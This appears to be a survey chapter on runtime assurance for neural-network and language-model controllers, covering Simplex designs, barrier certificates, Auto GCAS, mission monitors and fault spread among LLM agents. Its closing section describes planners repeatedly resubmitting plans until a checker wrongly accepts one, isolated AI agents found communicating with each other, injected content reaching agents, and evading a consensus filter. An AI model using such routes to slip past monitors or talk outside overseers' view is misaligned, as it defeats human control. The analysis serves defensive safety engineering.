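For cars, the international specification ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers both wrong answers from an undamaged network and random hardware errors. A manufacturer therefore needs evidence about both unfamiliar scenes and flipped bits, and must keep checking its safety argument after the cars are on the road. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor EASA's 2024 guidance sets a general limit on how many errors a monitor may miss or how many false alarms it may raise. Manufacturers have to derive those limits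 from the whole vehicle's safety target and from what the vehicle does when the alarm sounds.

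## Putting a verified backup around a learned controller

An alarm about a neural network is useful only if the machine has a safer alternative to following the network. Runtime assurance provides one through a trusted monitor and a fallback, which limit what the untrusted network can do during operation. Engineers prove that the monitor and fallback keep the machine safe whatever commands the network gives.

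### Two controllers and a switch

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto developed it at Carnegie Mellon University from the 1990s, according to *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, explain that its first purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update their software during operation. Simplex has three parts:

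- The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. It may be a neural network.
- The safety controller does the job less well, or just brings the machine to a stop, and is simple enough to verify.
- The decision logic monitors the machine and chooses which controller's commands reach the motors, brakes or control surfaces.

The monitors in "Detecting when a learned component is wrong" check a network's inputs and outputs. Simplex usually checks the machine's state instead, such as its speed and distance from an obstacle, so a network can give odd commands for hours without triggering the switch to the backup, as long as the machine stays far enough from danger.

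Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a more complicated advanced controller does not make the safety proof harder, and that engineers need not repeat the proof when they change that controller. This makes a neural network easier to retrain. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the advanced controller, and regard runtime assurance as an addition to that confidence.

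*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. Simplex therefore needs the same partitions and fault-containment regions as other critical software.

### The last moment to switch

The decision logic has to switch to the safety controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits. The recoverable set contains the admissible states from which the safety controller can keep the machine inside that set from then on. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is no longer recoverable.

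Consider a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second. Its safety controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after the decision. To stop, the car needs

15 × 0.2 + 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 metres.

The decision logic checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels 1.5 metres. If the obstacle is 23 metres away at one check and the logic does nothing, it will be 21.5 metres away at the next, which is too close. The logic must therefore switch at

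21.75 + 1.5 = 23.25 metres.

A common rule is to shrink the recoverable set by the largest change that can occur in one time step, and to switch to the backup as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set. The figure of 23.25 metres assumes that the car keeps a constant speed until it brakes, but the designer has to allow for the worst command the network can give. If the network could accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared until the brakes took effect, the car would reach 15.9 metres per second and need about 25.7 metres to stop.

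*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) describes a method that automatically generates two proofs from a model of the machine. One shows that the checks are frequent enough, and the other shows that the machine returns to a lower level of risk within a stated time.

The proof fails in practice if the car's perception system places the obstacle 5 metres too far away. When the measured distance is 23.25 metres, the true distance is 18.25. After the 0.2-second delay, 15.25 metres remain for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at

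√(15² − 2 × 6 × 15.25) ≈ 6.5 metres per second,

or about 23 kilometres per hour. The decision logic and the brakes have both worked exactly as designed.

### Barrier certificates and command filters

A stopping distance is enough to describe the recoverable set of a car on a straight road. For other machines, engineers look for a function h of the machine's state x that is zero or positive inside a safe set and negative outside it. They then show that the machine cannot cross the boundary. The condition is that, wherever h(x) = 0,

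dh/dt ≥ 0

while the safety controller is in charge. A function that satisfies such a condition is called a barrier certificate. If the machine starts inside the set, h can fall to zero but never below it.

A command filter applies a related inequality everywhere in the set:

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and the machine may approach quickly. The permitted rate of approach shrinks to zero at the boundary. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter chooses the one closest to what the advanced controller requested.

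For the car, ignoring the delays, h = d − v² ÷ 12, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v the speed. The inequality then limits the acceleration u:

u ≤ 6 × (γh ÷ v − 1).

The table shows the result at 15 metres per second, with γ = 1 per second, when the network outputs an acceleration command of 3 metres per second squared.

| Distance to obstacle | Highest permitted acceleration | Command after filtering |
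|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 6.5 m/s² | Accelerate at 3 m/s² |
| 40 m | 2.5 m/s² | Accelerate at 2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | −1.5 m/s² | Brake at 1.5 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | −6 m/s² | Brake at 6 m/s² |

A simple switch would pass on the network's request until the last moment and then brake as hard as possible. Hobbs and colleagues write that such abrupt interventions can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. A filter avoids this, but it needs more computation and starts intervening earlier. It minimizes the change to each command rather than the number of interventions.

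Finding h is the hard part. Programs can search for it automatically if polynomials describe the machine's motion, but the search takes a moderate to large amount of computation. The resulting set is often much smaller than the true recoverable set, and the methods do not scale well to machines with many state variables.

### Simulating the backup during operation

A machine can avoid the search for h by simulating, at each step, what would happen if its safety controller took over. The current state is recoverable if the predicted path stays within the safety limits and ends in a state the machine can safely maintain, such as a standstill for a car, a holding pattern for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Longer predictions cover more situations but are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

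*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses such checks so that the backup controller doesn't have to be verified in advance. This allows the use of powerful controllers that work well in practice but are hard to verify. Before carrying out a command from the advanced controller, the machine simulates that command followed by the backup's response. If the whole sequence is safe, the machine stores it and carries out the command. Otherwise, it rejects the command and follows the sequence it stored at the previous step, which has already passed the check.

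A poor backup therefore makes the machine reject more commands but does not make it unsafe. The backup can even be a neural network. In one of the two case studies, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, which never collided even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The guarantee requires a safe stored sequence at the start and an accurate simulation, so an error in the model of the aircraft could still cause a collision.

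### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The strongest evidence from service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the advanced controller is a human pilot. It entered service on US F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. The system continually predicts the path of one fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. If the path, including a safety buffer, would meet the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

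In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while his instructor radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From this, the developers concluded that pilots would not object to an automatic recovery that began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible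 moment. At the student's average rate of descent, an aircraft loses at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

One rescue shows the system can work, but not how often it fails. The task also suits runtime assurance unusually well. The ground does not move, the aircraft carries a map of it, and almost any F-16 pilot about to hit it would want to pull up. A driverless car has no stored map of pedestrians, and its network may come close to the safety boundary many times a day, while a fighter pilot rarely does.

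### The taxiing demonstration and ASTM F3269

In the taxiing test described in "Detecting when a learned component is wrong", Darren Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace connected the separate monitors to decision logic that could override the network's steering. Software tools generated critical parts of the system from formal specifications.

The aircraft stayed safe, but the demonstration tested only one kind of defect, a badly trained network. The setting was also favourable, because a taxiing aircraft can slow down and stop, and a single number describes how far it has strayed. The result supports the architecture but provides no failure rate and little evidence of how a similar system would perform in flight.

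The team based its design on F3269, a standard that ASTM International first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex for ordinary certification methods. ASTM revised it in 2021. The standard requires designers to define the boundaries of safe behaviour and determine how well the monitor covers them. The monitor, the switch and the recovery functions must meet the level of assurance required by the aircraft's safety assessment. The complex function does not have to meet that level by itself, because the other parts limit what it can do.

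F3269 also allows several recovery functions, for example to avoid other aircraft, the ground and no-fly zones. An aircraft may need two of these recoveries at once, and climbing away from the ground could bring it closer to another aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe the best way to design multiple recoveries as an active area of research. One approach is to combine them, as the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System does for ground and midair collisions.

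### The cost of switching early

Critics object that a cautious monitor wastes much of the performance that justified using a neural network. The objection has experimental support. Perception Simplex, a design for driverless cars, watches for obstacles that the network has missed and brakes to a full stop when it finds one. It does this with a conventional lidar program that is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

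y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, the program would be certain to find an object 0.6 metres high within 25 metres, enough for the car in the braking example. It would be certain to find one 0.4 metres high only within 15 metres, so the car could travel at no more than about 11.7 metres per second. But Perception Simplex cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, and it may stop for a vehicle parked beside the road.

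*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by letting the monitor use one of the network's outputs, the location of the lanes. Safety standards normally rule out such use. The monitor still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores those further away.

The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator on roads with no other traffic. To imitate the network missing an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination of design and obstacle position ten times.

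| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle near own lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Synergistic Simplex took about 15 seconds on the routes it completed, compared with 10.5 for the network alone. Neither protected design completed a route with an obstacle in the car's lane, because the researchers ended each run when the car stopped. In a second simulator, the monitor sent the missed obstacle to the planning software, which could then choose a new path before braking. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. Bansal and colleagues did not test both forms of communication in one car.

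They prove that using a learned output keeps the original guarantee if that output is independent of the component the monitor watches. A stage that prepares images for the obstacle detector would not qualify, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor. Lane detection qualifies in their model because lane and obstacle outputs don't depend on each other. However, the same network produces both from the same camera and lidar data, so a scene it processes badly could make both outputs wrong, just as one hard input can make several programs fail.

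Their formulas show what this would cost. Suppose that a lane error alone causes an accident half the time, that an uncorrected missed obstacle does so 90 per cent of the time, and that a lane error misleads the monitor half the time. If both errors occur, the probability of an accident is 95 per cent with no monitor, 50 per cent with Perception Simplex and

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 72.5 per cent

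with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues reply that neither design promises safety in this case, and that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. That is true, but whether the gain in performance is worth the extra risk depends on how often the two errors occur together, which they did not measure. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

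Providing several safety controllers can also reduce unnecessary switching, because one may recover from states that another cannot. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a method that analyses each controller in advance and then calculates its recoverable set for the current conditions. In a preliminary test with a control period of 50 milliseconds, the calculation took 0.0281 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The designer has to reserve enough time in each period for the worst case.

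### Switching back and forth

Switching back and forth between two controllers can make a machine unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. If the recoverable set and its margin are correct, switching cannot take the machine outside the set, but it can still shake the machine, wear out its motors or prevent it from finishing its task. In the traditional approach, once the safety controller takes over, it keeps control permanently. This prevents repeated switching, but a single false alarm can end the mission.

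Nesti and colleagues used two thresholds on a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright by turning a horizontal arm. They approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid,

xᵀPx < 1,

where x lists the two angles and their rates of change, and P is a table of numbers that makes the ellipsoid as large as possible. The value of xᵀPx is near 0 when the pendulum is balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the set. The safety controller takes over at 1 and keeps control until the value falls below 0.1. In one test, a strong push led the network to drive the pendulum towards a fall. The safety controller steadied it, and the network resumed control.

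The network and the safety software ran on one chip under a hypervisor, a program that gives each its own partition. In 10,000 measurements, the longest time from reading the sensors to receiving the network's output was 3.976 milliseconds, just under the limit of 4. If the output is late, the monitor can switch to the safety controller.

Nesti and colleagues did not predict the pendulum's next state, although they say that a stability guarantee needs this prediction. Without it, a single bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the next check. They never saw this happen, and they argue that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set. In simulations starting from states on the ellipsoid's edge, with the model's parameters varied by 5 per cent, the safety controller never failed. This is good evidence for one pendulum, but weaker than the proof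 that Simplex is supposed to provide.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that also hands control back to the network, but tries to correct it first. After the network gives a potentially unsafe command, the system retrains it during operation. Retraining cannot invalidate the safety proof because the proof does not depend on the network. Phan and colleagues applied the method to a rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas.

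A backup that takes over and keeps control can also block a learned controller that was about to succeed. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) studied a simulated spacecraft whose learned controller infers which actuator has failed and adapts to it. While it does this, the spacecraft may look out of control, and Shojaei found that a shield that switched to a safe mode and stayed there could suppress even a capable controller.

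His remedy is to give the network a deadline for recovery, which he sets by conformal prediction. If the spacecraft has not recovered by then, the backup takes over. With this rule, the learned controller remained 94.5 per cent autonomous, and the shield still caught failures to recover.

The deadline is based on how long successful recoveries take, which may be longer than the spacecraft can safely wait, so the designer must check separately that the backup can still recover when the deadline expires. The conformal guarantee also assumes that new faults resemble those used to set the deadline. For faults outside the range used in training, a retrained version of the controller recovered in only 57 to 67 per cent of cases.

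*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) optimises the moment of switching. Its formula balances how recoverable the machine will be, how much the switch improves recoverability, and how abrupt the handover is.

### Trusting the sensors

A verified safety controller does not help if the decision logic receives wrong data, as the 5-metre error in the braking example shows. If the error never exceeds 5 metres, increasing the margin and switching to the safety controller at 28.25 metres restores the guarantee, but the car then brakes earlier every time. The designer also needs evidence for the 5-metre limit, and the error has no such limit if a neural network misses the obstacle altogether.

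A better approach is to give the monitor data that does not pass through a neural network. Nesti and colleagues did this on a small rover that drove itself along a 20-metre course through their laboratory's corridors. The monitor used only lidar distances. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1 metre per second, and then stopped the rover until a person approved a restart.

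The rover stopped safely when the researchers commanded it to drive toward a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and it still finished the course.

These individual runs show that the mechanism works but do not establish a failure rate. The researchers also set the side distances below a full safety margin, because the corridor was only 2 metres wide and larger distances would have caused many unnecessary stops. They considered this acceptable because the network normally cannot command more than 1 metre per second. Protection at the sides therefore relied partly on a speed limit inside the untrusted controller, and the simulated attack raised that limit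 to 2 metres per second.

The network steered using the same lidar distances as the monitor, so a lidar that overstated the distance to an obstacle would have misled both. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate fault detector for the sensors but did not build one. Auto GCAS has such checks and does not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a navigation fault could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. During such a failure, the pilot flies without the protection, which is reasonable for a trained person. A driverless car that loses its monitor should instead move to a minimal risk condition while it still can.

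### Tasks without a simple safe controller

Simplex requires a simple controller that can keep the machine safe. This is easy to build for a rover, which can stop, but hard for a two-legged robot on a staircase. Hardware faults can also invalidate a backup that engineers verified for an undamaged machine. In Shojaei's simulation, an ordinary controller that did not account for faults recovered from none of the actuator faults he tested. The learned controller recovered from 97.8 per cent of faults that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4 per cent of those that changed its strength, if they were within the range used in training. The best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55 per cent of the faults that changed an actuator's strength.

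Engineers can choose an easier safe state, such as a spacecraft's safe mode, so that the backup does not have to complete the original task. They can use Black-Box Simplex, which allows a complicated backup if the machine can simulate it quickly and accurately. They can also restrict the machine to conditions in which a simple backup works, as Perception Simplex does by limiting the car's speed. Each option makes the machine less capable or requires a better model of it. If none is acceptable, the machine's safety still depends on the learned controller.

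Runtime assurance also needs a definition of danger that the decision logic can check. Distance from a wall is easy to calculate, but a robot commanded to deliver the wrong medicine may stay within every limit on speed and position. Checking such commands requires different methods (see "Faulty commands from learned planners and groups of agents").

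## Faulty commands from learned planners and groups of agents

Developers now let language models plan the work of some robots. The model turns an instruction into a series of commands, and conventional software carries them out. A command can be well formed and physically safe but still cause the task to fail, sometimes only several steps later.

Suppose an electric delivery van has 10 kilometres of range left. It has to collect a parcel 4 kilometres away and then drive 5 kilometres to its depot. The planner chooses a detour that adds 2 kilometres. The road is clear, so a Simplex monitor that checks only for collisions will not intervene. But the route is now 11 kilometres long, and the van will stop 1 kilometre short of the depot. Once it has driven more than 1 extra kilometre, no later command can get the parcel to the depot.

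### Checking a command against the whole mission

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) used a driving simulator to test a monitor for such mistakes. Each mission had checkpoints to pass, a goal to reach, restricted areas to avoid and a fuel budget. They altered the planner's commands so that the car skipped a checkpoint or reached it late, approached or entered a restricted area, or lost too much time to finish within its budget. Each fault began at a critical point, such as just before a checkpoint.

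Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the car's state x and the mission's progress z over the next H steps. It accepts the command only if

xₜ₊ₖ ∈ P and (xₜ₊ₖ, zₜ₊ₖ) ∈ M for k = 1, 2, …, H.

P contains the physically safe states, in which the car is far enough from other vehicles and from the edge of the road. M contains the states from which the car can still complete the mission. If any predicted state falls outside either set, the monitor substitutes a fallback that slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

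The table shows the results of 108 simulated runs per method. The success rates have a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points.

| What the monitor checks | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-area violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Physical safety, with a Simplex design | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Physical safety, in predicted states | 48% | 0% | 31% |
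| Mission rules, in the present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Physical safety and mission rules, in predicted states | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The physical safety checks detected no mission faults because they had no information about checkpoints or fuel. The monitor that checked mission rules only in the present state detected 41 per cent of the faults, but the car completed no more missions than with no monitor, because detection often came too late. Looking ahead one or two steps raised the success rate to just over 50 per cent, and looking ahead four steps raised it to 72 per cent. Looking beyond four steps brought almost no further gain.

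Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs that failed despite the new monitor. The fallback had started in all of them but could not save the mission, and 24 involved a failure of physical safety. Slowing down in lane does not help a car reach a missed checkpoint, so a mission monitor needs a fallback that can also plan a new route. Better recovery alone would not have saved every run, because detection was late or absent in nine.

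The planner in the main test followed fixed rules, and the inserted faults were kinds the monitor was built to check for. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, a neural network trained for motorway driving chose the commands. It completed 28 per cent of missions without a monitor, 25 per cent with a physical safety monitor and 75 per cent with the mission monitor. These results support checking the mission as well as the vehicle, but they come from a simple simulator and do not measure failure rates on real roads.

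### Commands that cannot be undone

A planner most needs to look ahead when a mistake would be permanent. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to repair a power unit at an uncrewed Moon base. The spare part listed in the inventory does not work. The only working parts are in units that are switched on, and removing one permanently damages its connector. Flight rules therefore require approval from Earth, which takes about five minutes. If the planner assumes approval will come, the robot may remove the part before Earth refuses.

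The researchers' solution is to treat commands differently depending on whether the robot can reverse their effects. The robot carries out reversible commands relying on the planner's assumptions, because a wrong assumption only wastes time. Before an irreversible command, it must verify every precondition by taking a measurement or asking Earth. The researchers prove that, if the measurements are correct, no irreversible command will run on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes.

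In 21,000 simulated trials with correct measurements, the new rule allowed no hazardous actions. A rule that always trusted the planner's assumptions allowed a hazardous action in 7 per cent of trials. Verifying the preconditions of every command is also safe but takes longer. With that method, the median run took 1.5 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.1 times under the new rule.

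Designers have to identify the irreversible commands in advance. Huang, Wei and colleagues list two: removing a part from a live unit and handing over cargo at its destination. If they had overlooked a third, the robot would have carried it out based on the planner's assumptions.

### Valid plans for the wrong task

A separate program can also check a whole plan before the robot starts. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) explains that such a program can block every plan that breaks its rules, however often the language model makes mistakes. But if the model misinterprets the instruction, its plan can satisfy every rule and still not do what the instruction asked.

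The robot planner in *OntoPlan* (2026) failed 17 of 150 tasks, although every plan it produced ran without violating a precondition. It produced no plan for one task, and in the other 16 it chose the wrong object or place or left out part of the goal. For example, it interpreted "the study" as a bedroom instead of a home office. *NSDL* (2026), which tests plans for teams of robots, reports 271 failures in 560 attempts. In 143 of those failures, the robots could have carried out the plan but would not have reached the goal. On 1,800 tasks of the kind used in training, only two plans failed in this way.

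A checker can also approve a plan because its own information is wrong. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a plan may pass verification while relying on outdated sensor data or an incomplete list of conditions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a system called RoboGuard, in which a second language model turns general safety rules into precise requirements for the current scene. This second model does not receive users' instructions, so those instructions cannot make it ignore the rules. The model still needs an accurate description of the scene. The survey concludes that checking plans cannot replace checking individual commands.

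A planner can ask a person when an instruction is unclear, but this safeguard can reduce the share of feasible tasks it plans correctly. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) tests a navigation planner that asks for clarification of doubtful instructions or rejects them. That planner correctly planned 43 per cent of the feasible multi-step tasks, compared with 80 per cent for the best of the other planners.

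### How errors spread between agents

Some developers divide a task among several language-model agents. In a hospital, one agent might search the records, a second check the result, and a third decide where a robot goes. If the first agent wrongly reports that the medicine is in room 4, its message still arrives on time and in the right format, so timing and format checks miss the error. Separate power supplies and clocks do not stop the error from spreading, and the receiving agent may have nothing to compare the report with.

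Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six groups that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The tasks were programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, used newer models and did not tamper with the agents, but dropped, delayed or altered the messages between them in more than 29,000 runs. The arrangements of agents ranked differently in the two experiments.

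| Arrangement | Performance lost with one faulty agent (2024) | Tasks completed with faulty messages (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Flat group | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Hierarchy | 5.5% | 3.2% |

The 2024 and 2026 arrangements share names, but their agents are connected differently. In the 2024 hierarchies, the top agent compared several agents' answers to the same question. In the 2026 hierarchy, the supervisor received all its evidence from one worker along one path. The flat group had a second path from the worker to the deciding agent, and that path usually still carried the correct evidence. When a fault occurred before the paths split, the flat group's advantage was less than 1 percentage point.

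The 53 per cent figure therefore depends on where the faults occurred. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main test occurred after the paths had divided, which favoured the flat group. Some tasks also counted as failures if the answer was right but the required evidence had not arrived. More generally, a second path helps if the fault does not reach it. Switching to a different language model, by contrast, recovered at most 4.5 per cent of the failures.

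How far an error spreads also depends on which agent it enters through. In one system tested in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an error that entered at the central agent spread to the whole group every time. When an error entered at an agent on the edge, the spread was 9.7 per cent.

About a fifth of the failures in the 2026 message experiment gave no immediate sign, but the proportion was 76 per cent when part of a message was missing and the rest was still readable. Checking messages can recover much of the lost performance. Huang, Zhou and colleagues added an inspector agent that corrected messages, and instructed the other agents to challenge what they received. In one chain of programming agents, a faulty member reduced the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and these changes raised it to 75.0. But an inspector that uses a language model can be misled as well. All six original groups accepted incorrect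 code when the bug was labelled in a comment as fixed.

Zhou and colleagues instead checked whether messages contained the required evidence and fetched it again if it was missing. With this check, a chain of agents recovered in all 18 runs when only the first delivery was corrupted, but never recovered when the fault also affected the repeat deliveries.

Voting and debate offer little protection if every agent starts from the same wrong information. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six arrangements of agents, including voting and debate, with three language models. Giving a false statement to one agent reduced accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Putting it in the agents' shared input reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 points. The largest model was the most accurate without faults, but groups using it still lost 21 to 33 points.

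### Agreement is not truth

An agent that sends plausible but wrong messages resembles a computer with a Byzantine fault. In theory, a group of 3f + 1 members can reach agreement despite f faulty members, but only if the healthy members follow a suitable protocol exactly. Language models often fail to reach agreement when they are merely asked to agree.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of agents could agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. With no faulty agents, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of 16. Telling the agents that some members might be malicious, when none were, reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. When malicious agents were added, they mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to an invalid result.

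Conventional software can screen out malicious agents' proposals better than the other agents can. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used a filter that discards the B lowest and B highest proposals before each agent sees them, where B is the number of malicious agents the system should tolerate. If B is 1 and the proposals are 20, 22, 23, 25 and 50, the agent receives only 22, 23 and 25. In one test with 15 honest agents and two malicious ones, the honest agents agreed in one of ten runs without the filter and in all ten with it.

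This test favoured the filter because the malicious agents proposed extreme values and did not know about it. Anand and Pappas note that an agent could evade the filter by proposing values within the range of honest agents' proposals. In both experiments, each malicious agent also sent the same proposal to every receiver, so neither experiment tested the conflicting messages that make Byzantine faults difficult.

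The filter also works only on values that can be sorted. There is no middle value between "go to the pharmacy" and "go to the kitchen". Lala and Harper raise the same objection to approximate voting on operating modes. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each agent scores its neighbours' written answers and ignores the lowest-scoring ones. This works with text, but an agent that has made the same mistake as most of its neighbours may discard the correct answer.

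Even a perfect protocol would guarantee only that the agents agree. Suppose four agents read a medicine label and all misread 15 milligrams as 50. A protocol that tolerates one faulty agent will lead them to agree unanimously on 50. Adding more agents may not help, since different language models often make the same mistakes. Scanning the barcode on the package would be a better check, because it does not depend on a language model reading the label.

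### Accidental and adaptive faults

Engineers designed classical fault containment for accidental faults. A cracked solder joint produces a wrong value whether or not the monitor can detect it. A learned planner can produce a new plan after each rejection, and so may eventually find one that the checker wrongly accepts. This can happen without any hostile intent. If a checker wrongly accepts 1 bad plan in 100, and a planner submits 100 different bad plans, the probability that at least one gets through is

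1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent,

provided that the checker's mistakes are independent. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk. But developers can create the same problem during training if they reward the planner for every plan that passes the checker. A coverage figure measured with random faults is therefore weak evidence about a planner that has adapted to its monitor.

Isolating agents is similarly difficult. Designers of redundant computers look for paths along which damage can spread, such as a shared power supply. Agents that can write files and run other programs may have many more such paths, including some that nobody intended for communication. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in an August 2026 investigation that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which hostile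 content placed in shared documents reached 60 to 80 per cent of the agents. It also describes a security guarantee that holds for a single agent but not when that agent uses another as a tool.

Some guarantees hold even when faults are not accidental. The proof for the lunar robot covers every plan its planner could propose, and a proof of separation between two partitions covers anything a program in either one might do. An adaptive planner could still cause harm if it can influence the measurements or finds a harmful action that the designers did not list as irreversible.
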